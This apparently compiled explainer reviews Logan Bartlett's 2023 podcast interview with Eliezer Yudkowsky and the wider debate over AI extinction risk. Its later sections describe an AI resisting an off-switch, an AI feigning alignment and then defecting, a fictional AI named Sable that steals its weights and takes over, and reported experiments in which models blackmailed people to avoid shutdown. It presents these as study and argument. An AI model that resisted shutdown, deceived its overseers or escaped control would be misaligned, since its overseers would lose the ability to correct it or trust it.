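# Logan Bartlett's 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI doom and stopping AI

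## The interview, the two speakers and the ideas it assumes

*Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity* is episode 63 of the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show, dated 6 May 2023. In it, the venture investor Logan Bartlett interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who thinks everyone on Earth will die if companies keep building more capable AI with present methods. The audio is listed at 3 hours, 17 minutes and 57 seconds under the podcast's older name, Cartoon Avatars (2023), and the video is about five minutes shorter.

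The episode first had a bleaker title, which survives in upcarta's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Says It's Too Late to Save Humanity* (2023), an entry on a site where people recommend things to read and watch. "Too late" probably overstates the case, since Bartlett gave fourteen minutes near the end to "the most optimistic path to us surviving". His written description of the episode has a similar problem, as it credits Yudkowsky with the conclusion that AI will "inevitably" lead to humanity's demise. Yudkowsky's writing at the time was more conditional. In a long reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted that week (writing as thezvi, in *AI #11*), he said he was not claiming that the problem "would be impossible if we had decades of time" and unlimited attempts, though he expects humanity to have neither.

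Bartlett wrote that he wanted to understand Yudkowsky's views, learn more about AI, and help "bridge the divide" between people who think humanity is headed for disaster and people who see no great problem. He also assured listeners that Yudkowsky "genuinely believes all of the stuff he says", which suggests that his thesis still sounded strange to a technology audience in May 2023.

### The two speakers

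Bartlett invests in software companies for Redpoint Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm that manages about $6 billion and has backed Netflix, Twilio and Snowflake. His usual guests are founders and other investors. Four episodes earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had argued the opposite case to Yudkowsky's in *So AI Is Not Going to Kill Us All?* on The Logan Bartlett Show.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Many readers know him first for his essays on cognitive bias and clear thinking, which appeared on the forum LessWrong and later as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

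MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with a purpose nearly opposite to its present one. According to a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on the institute's early writing, he and his colleagues set it up to speed up the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than humans take over driving technological change. Around 2001 Yudkowsky feared that "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, would destroy humanity unless a superhuman AI arrived first. He later stopped believing that a smarter mind would be kind by default. Metacast's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode on the movement's history, treats this change as part of a wider turn among extreme techno-optimists, which it traces from the Extropians of the 1980s, who hoped technology would free people from biological limits. This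 history makes it hard to dismiss Yudkowsky as someone who dislikes technology, but it also shows that he was confident of a different apocalypse twenty years earlier.

Yudkowsky has not softened his views since the interview. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Sam Harris's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025).

### A spring of interviews

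MIRI (2023) shifted its focus that year towards broad public communication, and the Bartlett episode came late in the run of appearances that followed from this shift, after three other long interviews. The first, on 20 February, was Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), on a cryptocurrency show whose hosts wrote that the conversation "sent us into an existential crisis". On 29 March TIME published Yudkowsky's (2023) *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, in which he called for an international ban on training the most powerful systems. Fridman (2023), *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, an interview of well over three hours, appeared a day later. Dwarkesh Patel's four-hour *Why AI Will Kill Us, Aligning LLMs, Nature of Intelligence, SciFi* (2023) followed on 6 April, and Yudkowsky gave a short TED talk the same month.

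Those hosts wanted different things from him. The published outline of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode lists 52 minutes on how AI might kill people, but the last forty minutes cover consciousness, aliens, ego, mortality and love. In the Dwarkesh Podcast description, Patel says he spent four hours trying to find reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and he directs impatient listeners to more than an hour of debate about why he still thinks doom is unlikely. The Bankless hosts had planned a general episode on AI, and its chapters run from ChatGPT to "How Long Do We Have?".

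Bartlett's chapter list reads more like an investor's due diligence. He asked about Yudkowsky's history, then how AI could cause disaster, then whether the industry could fix the problems as they arose. The question "Can't we let tech develop AI and then fix the problems?" comes from someone who has watched software companies ship early and patch later. The Fridman and Bankless outlines have no chapter like that one, or like Bartlett's last, which spends less than four minutes on the role of venture capitalists.

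### The course of the conversation

The show published a description and 22 timed chapters with the episode, but no transcript. The chapter titles and times are good evidence of what Bartlett raised and how long the two men discussed it, but not of how Yudkowsky replied. His arguments therefore have to come from articles, posts and other interviews, mostly from the same months, and he may have put them differently to Bartlett.

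Bartlett first asked Yudkowsky to define artificial intelligence and explain the purpose of a "firm alarm". This was evidently a slip for "fire alarm", Yudkowsky's name for a public signal that would let everyone admit at once that the danger is real. From about the nineteenth minute they discussed Yudkowsky's past, including his background, the Singularity Institute and, for twelve minutes, the thought that "maybe AI doesn't end up automatically doing the right thing". A chapter on an AI safety conference came next. The show notes link to one held in Puerto Rico by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. An eleven-minute chapter with the unexplained heading "Disaster Monkeys" took the conversation past the hour.

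The technical part follows, starting with fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in days to months, too quick for society to respond. The interview then covers the loss function, protein folding (how a chain of amino acids takes on its working shape) and "the deadly stuff", which is the longest chapter at nearly 22 minutes.

For the next forty minutes, Bartlett asked mainly whether events could go any other way. He asked why the outcome was inevitable, whether the technology industry could build first and fix problems later, and what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the language models OpenAI released in 2020 and March 2023. The last and longest part, almost 21 minutes, is headed "The trajectory of AI is inevitable", with the quotation marks in the original. The conversation then moved to Elon Musk's role in OpenAI and to an interview with Sam Altman, the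 company's chief executive.

Many newcomers would first ask why anything superintelligent would pursue ending humanity, but the list reaches that question only after three hours. By then, Bartlett may well have heard much of the answer in the part listed as "the deadly stuff".

### Reception

The warmest praise came from Liron Shapira, who on 7 May called the interview his "#1 content recommendation of the last few years" and repeated the recommendation the next day, according to upcarta. Shapira was not a neutral listener, since he describes his outlook as that of "a Yudkowskian" in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, and the first link in Bartlett's show notes goes to one of Shapira's posts. MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, called the episode "possibly the best multi-hour video introduction to AI risk" and marked it with a star in its press kit.

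Mowshowitz shares much of Yudkowsky's worry too, but his verdict is more useful because he compared the interviews. He thought this one worked because Bartlett asked his questions and "stood back to let Eliezer answer". He found Patel's more fun and deeper in important places, but suited to people who already knew the arguments. He advised newcomers to hear Bartlett's interview before Patel's.

No detailed criticism of this episode seems to have appeared. Critics complained about Yudkowsky's media campaign as a whole. One commenter on the Patel interview wished that he had spent the time on a proper paper, with definitions and references that critics could attack. In *AI #11* Mowshowitz reported a Twitter poll in which about 70% thought Yudkowsky should keep doing podcasts and 30% did not, and warned of diminishing returns if Yudkowsky kept saying the same things. People who already agreed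 with Yudkowsky found the interview a good introduction, but it is unknown whether it persuaded anyone on the other side of Bartlett's divide.

### Training, alignment and superintelligence

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a language model such as GPT-4, the input is text and the output is a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

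Training improves them by means of a loss function, a numerical score of error. The developers feed the model a passage whose continuation they know and look up the probability p that it gave to the word that really came next. The usual loss for that word is −ln(p). If the model gave the right word a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 50% it is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.01. Calculus then yields, for each weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how much the average loss L over a batch of examples would rise if that weight rose slightly. The computer moves every weight a small step the other way:

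w(new) = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Repeated over an enormous amount of text, it turns random numbers into a system that can write essays and programs. A later stage uses people's ratings of whole answers, and adjusts the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely.

The engineers choose the training examples and how to score the outputs, and the training procedure finds weights that score well. The engineers never write down what the system should aim at. A low loss means only that the system's outputs score well on the training examples, and many different internal arrangements could produce those same outputs but behave differently on other inputs.

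Yudkowsky's standard illustration, which he used again in the reply to Chalmers, is natural selection. Evolution selected human ancestors for how many surviving descendants they left, yet people did not end up with an inner drive to leave as many as possible. They got drives that happened to go with reproduction in the ancestral environment. Soares made the same point about diet on the podcast Clearer Thinking in October 2025, saying that a taste for fatty food led people to eat well until they invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. In an April 2023 post that MIRI summarises, Soares had argued that it is misleading to say primates stretched a concept of genetic fitness too far, because their drives had never been connected to such a concept.

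Yudkowsky predicts from this that "some similar weird thing" will come out of gradient descent. The human case shows that an optimising process can produce a general intelligence whose aims differ from what the process optimised for. It is only one case, though, and AI developers, unlike natural selection, can choose training examples with a purpose in mind, inspect the result and train again.

Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Those new situations are where most of the difficulty lies. A chatbot that answers politely in testing has shown good behaviour only in conditions like the tests. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky worries about the move to conditions where the AI is smarter than its trainers. He predicts that people will then face something that "does not want what we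 want".

In the Chalmers reply, he distinguishes two possible targets for alignment. One is to give a system human values in full, so that it could safely act alone. He thinks these values occupy a small part of the space of possible goals, and remarks that even a 100-bit target, one choice out of 2^100 (roughly a million trillion trillion), would be hard to hit without precise aim. He offers the 100-bit figure as an illustration and does not derive it.

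The other target is corrigibility, meaning a system that may not share all human values but lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI studied one of the simplest versions, a switch that changes which of two goals a system pursues. If the system is designed only to achieve the first goal, it has a reason to stop anyone pressing the switch, since a press would make that goal less likely to be met. If it is also rewarded for being switched, it may instead have a reason to get the switch pressed. MIRI looked for a design that avoids both problems and stays stable when the system reasons about itself, but Yudkowsky says it did not find one. One small institute's failure does not show that corrigibility is impossible. The problem also assumes a system that consistently maximises a well-defined goal, and a language model may not work that way.

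Superintelligence means an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task, including planning, persuasion and research, not just at a single task such as chess. The episode notes for Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) similarly distinguish better chatbots from systems that could outperform all humans "across every cognitive task". In the week of the Bartlett interview, Yudkowsky reposted another attempt at a definition, which listed four advantages of software over brains: it runs faster, can copy itself instantly, holds far more in working memory and can have its code edited. Mowshowitz objected that a system could have all four and not be superintelligent, or lack some and still be superintelligent. The list is more useful as an explanation of why AI might not stop at the human level after reaching it. Because of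 that possibility, Yudkowsky thinks alignment must be solved before AI becomes superintelligent, since a superintelligent system with the wrong aims would not let anyone change them.

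## Why Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to kill everyone

Yudkowsky's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can become far more capable than humans at every kind of thinking.
2. Training an AI to score well does not give it the aim its makers intended.
3. Almost any aim gives an AI reasons to gather resources and to stay switched on.
4. In a conflict with such an AI, humans would lose.
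5. So if anyone builds one with present methods, the default outcome is human extinction.

Bartlett's chapters on fast takeoff, the loss function, protein folding, "the deadly stuff" and why a superintelligence would pursue ending humanity all fall under items on this list. The fullest spoken version of the argument from those months is in the *Full Transcript* of the February 2023 Bankless interview. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that Yudkowsky first posted in June 2022, is a denser written version.

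### How far and how fast AI could pass human ability

Yudkowsky sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after roughly a day of playing against itself, without learning from any human games.

He explained superintelligence with an idea from finance, which suited the Bankless audience. An ordinary investor cannot forecast next week's price of Microsoft stock better than the market does. Similarly, a person looking at a move by Stockfish, a very strong chess program, cannot find a better one, even if the move is not perfect. A superintelligence would have that advantage over all of humanity, on every task.

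Yudkowsky describes fast takeoff as a way AI might become superhuman. In this scenario, a laboratory gets ten times the budget or finds a better algorithm, and its AI crosses a threshold, most obviously the point where it "can write the next AI". Each system then builds a more capable successor.

Robin Hanson disputes this part most strongly. He discussed fast takeoff on The Logan Bartlett Show a month before Yudkowsky's episode, and had just restated his position in Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Again* (2023). He expects that sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI, the world economy will go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few months. But he expects the change to take about a decade, because single innovations have almost always been tiny compared with the world economy. Even farming and industry, two of the largest exceptions, lifted big parts of the world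 together.

Hanson argues that one project could race ahead of everyone else only if many unusual things happened at once. The project would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and keep competitors from copying it. The resulting system would have to be better in nearly all important areas, manage its own enormous growth, and act as an agent with its own plans. Its goals would also have to change radically without its owners noticing, even though they test and monitor it. Hanson rates the whole scenario at "much less than one percent" in excerpts from his essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* posted by Panickssery (2023). When The Logan Bartlett Show released the episode, Liron Shapira put his own chance of doom at 45% and Hanson's at under 1%. Neither estimate changed much afterwards. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira reported roughly 50% for himself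 and under 1% for Hanson following a two-hour debate in July 2024.

Yudkowsky has partly revised his view of how fast AI will advance. He told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2023 that AI was staying near the human level for longer than he had imagined, and that he now expected this to continue. He still thought takeoff would begin once AI systems became better than people at building AI. When Patel asked how long that might take, he shrugged.

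Patel had also suggested that self-improvement would be slow, because each new system might need another billion-dollar training run. Hanson doubts that skill with language is enough to start a takeoff. He added to his Overcoming Bias post that a model that predicts text as well as people would still have to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI, and even that might not be enough.

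These objections make it less likely that one project will leave all the others behind. They do little to weaken the first premise, since Hanson also thinks AI will probably come to dominate the world economy. A slower transition would give people more time to test AI systems, but they would still eventually have to deal with superhuman ones.

### Why a good score may not produce the intended aim

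Yudkowsky relies mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection selected human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning how many copies of their genes reached later generations, including copies in relatives. A brother shares on average half of a person's genes and a first cousin an eighth, so two brothers or eight cousins count as much as that person.

Over millions of generations, genes that raised this score spread, but they gave people only desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, that tended to produce descendants in their ancestors' environment. People later became clever enough to change their surroundings and invented contraception, which lets them satisfy the desire for sex without having children. If natural selection had made people want to raise the score itself, Yudkowsky says, they would find condoms revolting, and men would fight for the right to donate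 to sperm banks.

In the AI version, the loss function corresponds to fitness, gradient descent to natural selection, and the training examples to the ancestral environment. Contraception corresponds to any new option that opens up when a system becomes more capable than it was in training. Yudkowsky does not claim to know what an AI would choose, but his "wild guess" is that a system trained hard to predict people might come to like tiny things that count as people by its own standard and are easier to predict.

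Some critics deny that evolution failed at all. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that propagating one's genes means passing on one's traits, and that most people do want children. Patel raised the same objection. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has yet offered parents a better option, such as healthier, slightly cleverer children whose DNA has all been replaced with another material carrying rewritten information. He thinks people would accept if their friends were doing it, while Patel thought most would refuse. Nobody can test this, so contraception shows that human desires have partly diverged from reproduction, but not how far they would diverge.

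Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put his own estimate of doom at around 5%, made a more technical objection in his 2023 reply to the Bankless interview. Evolution acts on the genome, which sets up how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. It does not directly edit what the brain has learned, and every child has to learn afresh. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when one can only choose the shape of its fuselage. He therefore treats ancient and modern humans as two systems, each trained from scratch on different data, which one would expect to differ more than a single trained system would across two environments. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights where an AI stores what it has learned. The training text is also full of human values, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward.

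Pope explains the desire for ice cream in the same way. Someone eats it, an inborn reward circuit fires, and the person learns to want more. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what they reward.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a response to the 2025 book, compares training to animal breeding, in which the breeder picks the traits he wants. When Patel suggested something similar, Yudkowsky said that breeding works better when the creatures are less intelligent than the breeder and when they stay in the environment where he bred them.

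In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ a great deal, but they think the difference makes things worse. Natural selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes. That left no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes for real friendliness were a compact way to make someone look like a good friend. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for such shortcuts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can learn to predict how a friendly person talks without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

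This is a reasonable warning against inferring an AI's character from conversation, but it also weakens the original analogy. If gradient descent is that different from natural selection, we can infer little from the human case about what aims gradient descent will produce, though the case still shows that the problem is possible.

The behaviour of existing AI models is more direct evidence. A blogger who reviewed the 2025 book puts the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He argues that current models are friendly and that the reasoning they write out before answering looks friendly too. He adds that they are not yet clever enough to hide a plan to take over, and that nobody has seen them make one.

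Yudkowsky answers, in his list for MIRI, that some problems will appear only in more capable systems, such as an AI deliberately looking well aligned to deceive its programmers. Friendly behaviour now is still some evidence that training can work, but only for systems no smarter than the people testing them.

### Why almost any aim could be dangerous

An instrumental goal is something, such as getting resources or staying switched on, that an agent seeks because it helps with almost any final aim. Yudkowsky told Patel that even something with no desire for power "needs power to get there" if it wants anything else. He doesn't expect AI to hate people, but he told the Bankless hosts that "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

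He used chess again to explain how he can predict the outcome without knowing the AI's plan. He can't guess Stockfish's next move, since that would require playing as well as Stockfish, but he knows Stockfish will win. Similarly, he thinks that for nearly any aim an AI might have, some arrangement of the Earth's matter would serve it better than one that includes living people and their farms, so an AI that left everyone alive would have missed a better option.

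This argument works only if the AI pursues its aim without limit. The blogger objects that most human aims don't require anyone to conquer the Earth, and he sees no convincing reason to expect an AI to maximise anything without bound. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money indefinitely. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began. The blogger replies that such arguments rest on disputable assumptions about rationality and don't show that a system must have goals about the state of the world.

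Yudkowsky and Soares reply that goals come with competence. A chess program that reliably wins will protect its queen, whether or not it feels anything. In their words, "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want". Companies are also building agents on purpose, because customers will pay for software that carries out long tasks. So AI that pursues goals is quite likely. But an agent can work hard to finish a task and then stop, and in this reply they do not explain why it would go on to use all the matter on Earth.

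The evidence about self-preservation is mixed. The blogger mentions experiments in which the AI company Anthropic found that leading models would use blackmail to avoid shutdown. He also mentions later work in which Google DeepMind researchers attributed this to confusion about what the models were supposed to do and found that the models stopped resisting when asked.

Patel offered the more hopeful comparison that humans have been generally intelligent for hundreds of thousands of years and spruce trees still exist. Yudkowsky answered that the trees will survive in the long run only if some people specifically want them to, and that an AI with a vague liking for life might be just as satisfied with bacteria. He is right that a hopeful prediction about an AI's motives needs a reason, but so does his assumption that the AI will have no liking for people, or too little to matter.

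### Whether humans would lose

People often ask how a program on a computer could hurt anyone. Yudkowsky had long used advanced molecular technology as his example of how an AI might gain physical power, with people unwittingly doing the laboratory work. Protein folding matters here because a protein's shape determines what it does, so anyone who can predict shapes is closer to designing useful molecules on a computer. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. Then AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict many protein shapes accurately, and Yudkowsky remarks drily in the list on MIRI's website that "one hears less of this" now.

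The example shows that intelligence can remove an obstacle that looked physical. Yudkowsky presents his scenario as a lower bound, since a human could think of it and a superintelligence would probably find a better plan. But predicting the shapes of natural proteins is much easier than inventing new machinery that works the first time, and AlphaFold 2 learned from shapes that people had spent decades measuring in laboratories.

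In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The book tells the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and eventually takes over the world. Kraus notes that people could stop Sable at each obstacle it passes. AI companies and laboratories could improve their security, and cheap language models could check an AI's messages and memory for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to prevent a takeover.

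Hanson would add that large organisations are already a kind of superintelligence compared with one person. Their leaders take more than their share from owners and customers, but competition keeps the losses bearable. He thinks people could tolerate losses two or four times as large from AI-run ventures.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would need few experiments, since it would learn far more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also expect other AIs to be no help, because if nobody knows how to align any of them, the AIs may cooperate with each other and leave humans out. The objection about rival AIs therefore depends on showing that some of them would side with humanity.

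When Sable's story begins, the AI can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet nobody does serious safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus found this unrealistic in 2025, and even less plausible for a future in which AI has Sable's abilities. Humans would probably lose a determined fight against a true superintelligence, but it is much less clear that they would lose to the very capable systems that come before it.

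### From possible to nearly certain

Yudkowsky claims that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, which needs much more support than the claim that it could. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would gladly accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the hard part is getting the chance below near-certainty at all.

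The blogger who arrived at 2.6% did so by listing ways that humanity might escape. He gives a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them well enough. If it doesn't, he gives 70% to researchers solving the problem some other way, 60% to people shutting AI down after a near miss, and 20% to the AI being unable to disempower humanity. The chance that every escape fails is then:

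0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

An overall probability of 99.5% would require about 99.9% confidence in each of these five steps. None of the evidence above supports that. With 90% confidence in each step, the overall probability is only 59%.

The low figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. If ordinary training failed to align AI, that would suggest alignment is hard, so the chance that other methods succeed should arguably be lower. Lowering that chance from 70% to 30%, and the chance of a timely shutdown from 60% to 30%, raises the total to about 11%. Yudkowsky warned Patel about splitting an outcome into stages this way. He recalled that the forecaster Nate Silver had split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, given each less than even odds, and concluded that Trump had almost no chance.

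Yet Yudkowsky reasons about survival in much the same way. He told Patel that humanity would need to halt AI development, have a plan for what to do next and then carry it out properly, and he put neither of the first two above 50%. A lot therefore depends on which outcome one treats as the default. Extinction is the default only if both training rarely produces an AI that cares about people and an AI that doesn't care about them would pursue its aims without limit. The friendly behaviour of existing models is some evidence against the first claim, at least at present levels of ability, and nobody has shown that the second is true.

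The blogger reports that the median AI expert put the risk at about 5% in 2023 and that skilled forecasters tend to say under 1%, though he adds that those forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. His own estimate is 2.6%, which he calls a "totally fucking insane" risk for the world to run, and he thinks a reader is more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash. At that level of risk he would put much more effort into alignment research and take many other precautions, whereas at 99.5% almost the only thing worth trying is to stop AI development.

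## Whether companies can build AI first and fix the problems later

Most people who build technology would release an AI product, find out what goes wrong and fix it, rather than stop development or wait for a complete theory of alignment. On The Logan Bartlett Show, Bartlett spent eight and a half minutes on this view, in the chapter "Can't we let tech develop AI and then fix the problems?"

### How other technologies became safe

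The history of engineering mostly supports the industry's view that it can build first and fix problems later. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure inside until the cabin burst, which showed that ordinary flights had gradually cracked the metal. Later airliners were safer because engineers knew this. Similarly, governments tightened the rules for testing drugs after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe birth defects. Software companies routinely fix their products, often within hours of a failure. Nobody foresaw all these faults, and a manufacturer that waited until it had foreseen them would never have released anything.

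Sam Altman made this argument about AI in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) He argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt, and that developers should keep learning from weaker systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. He also wrote that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential. Altman and Yudkowsky therefore agree that having only one shot would be very dangerous, but disagree about whether gradual release can avoid that situation.

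### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky accepts that sciences normally mature through trial and error, and he cites AI as an example. In 1955 the founders of the field proposed that ten researchers could make substantial progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. That progress took about seventy years, but their optimism hurt nobody.

He doesn't expect alignment researchers to get the same chance to fail and try again, for these reasons:

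1. People can repair a failure only if they survive it.
2. They can safely test an AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but it will differ in important ways from one that is strong enough.
3. Eventually somebody will run the first AI that is strong enough, using methods that have worked only on weaker ones.
4. So those methods must work on that first critical attempt.

Researchers may have made thousands of earlier attempts by then. The critical one is the first in which failure would be fatal.

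Yudkowsky usually compares building AI with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was incredibly unlikely and went ahead. He asks people to imagine instead that anyone could make nuclear weapons out of laundry detergent, that the piles produced gold, and that a large enough pile would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody could calculate how large. The safety of small piles would be little evidence that the next one was safe, and the gold would give people a reason to build it.

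### Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

The second step is the weakest. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore suggest a failure rate below 0.3%. But the calculation assumes that future cases resemble the trials. If a stronger AI has options that no tested AI had, the thousand trials put no limit on how often it will fail.

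Supporters of gradual release can reply that each new model is only a little stronger than one people have already used, so the cases do resemble each other. But a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that only looked well aligned would have a reason to stop cooperating as soon as it expected to win a fight with people.

This would require an AI whose hidden aims survive training and which judges its own chances well. An overconfident AI would try too early and fail, giving people the kind of warning that the Comet crashes gave engineers. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any warning on a scale that matches the danger. He predicted on the Bankless podcast that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed a million people.

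There is some evidence that lessons from earlier AI systems carry over to later ones. In 2017 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and several colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same basic idea, learning from human judgements, to make ChatGPT more helpful. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with the idea but is ambivalent about what it shows. He said that stopping chatbots from threatening their users "isn't the same problem at all" as aligning a superintelligence, then added that getting an AI to do what its makers want is "at the very core, a similar problem".

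Yudkowsky often compares alignment to computer security, where a system can look safe for years until a clever attacker arrives. The comparison also supports his opponents' case, since cryptographers find many flaws by attacking one another's systems before criminals do. Yudkowsky would like some cryptographers to start breaking AI systems.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that the theory cannot be falsified. They have an interest in the answer, since they published the critique on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. The complaint is still fair, because if good behaviour in weak systems never counts against the theory, it is hard to see what would. Yudkowsky had told the Bankless audience that his claim is falsifiable,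 but that if it "fails to be falsified, then everyone is dead". This is logically sound, but it gives people nothing to check beforehand. His more specific predictions are more useful, because researchers can already look for deception in the models they have.

### What people could predict about GPT-3 and GPT-4

Bartlett next asked about the big jumps between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The answer matters because people who plan to fix each new model as it comes need some idea of what the next one will be able to do.

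Developers can predict the loss very well. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described fitting a curve to the results of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of compute used in training, b is a negative number, and c is the error that would remain no matter how much compute the company used. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems.

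Other abilities were harder to predict. One test asked models whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its result. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did very well. GPT-3's skill at arithmetic had been a similar surprise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that loss fell smoothly as models grew, but the second-largest model could add and subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the largest almost always could.

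Some of these jumps come from the scoring. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) pointed out that all-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look sudden. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time will get a two-digit answer right 49% of the time. At 99% per digit, it will get the answer right 98% of the time.

That is reassuring about arithmetic but less so about long plans, which also fail if any step fails. An AI that is 95% reliable at each step completes a fifty-step plan about 8% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable completes it about 61% of the time. So even if progress is steady and well measured, an AI could go quite quickly from nearly always failing at something dangerous to usually succeeding.

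Yudkowsky admitted that he too had failed to foresee ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that he had not expected AI to beat people in rap battles before the end of the world. He thought GPT-3 was the real leap and ChatGPT was mainly a commercial version of it, with no chance of taking over the world. His surprises support his view that nobody can forecast AI in detail, but they are also a reason to doubt his own detailed forecasts.

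### Waiting for an alarm

If companies build AI first and fix the problems later, someone has to notice when to stop. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there will be no signal that everyone accepts.

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees only calm faces. Yudkowsky says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without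 looking foolish.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AI will produce only ambiguous warning signs. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he was flying two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered hesitant answers.

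Surveys are no more reliable as forecasts. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues reported in 2017, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years, but when asked about every task instead, they gave even odds within 44 years.

People can also dispute what each milestone shows once AI reaches it. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

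The computer scientist Oren Etzioni took the opposite view. He expected early warning signs, or "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas, to give people time to act. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that such signs help only if they come well before AI reaches human level.

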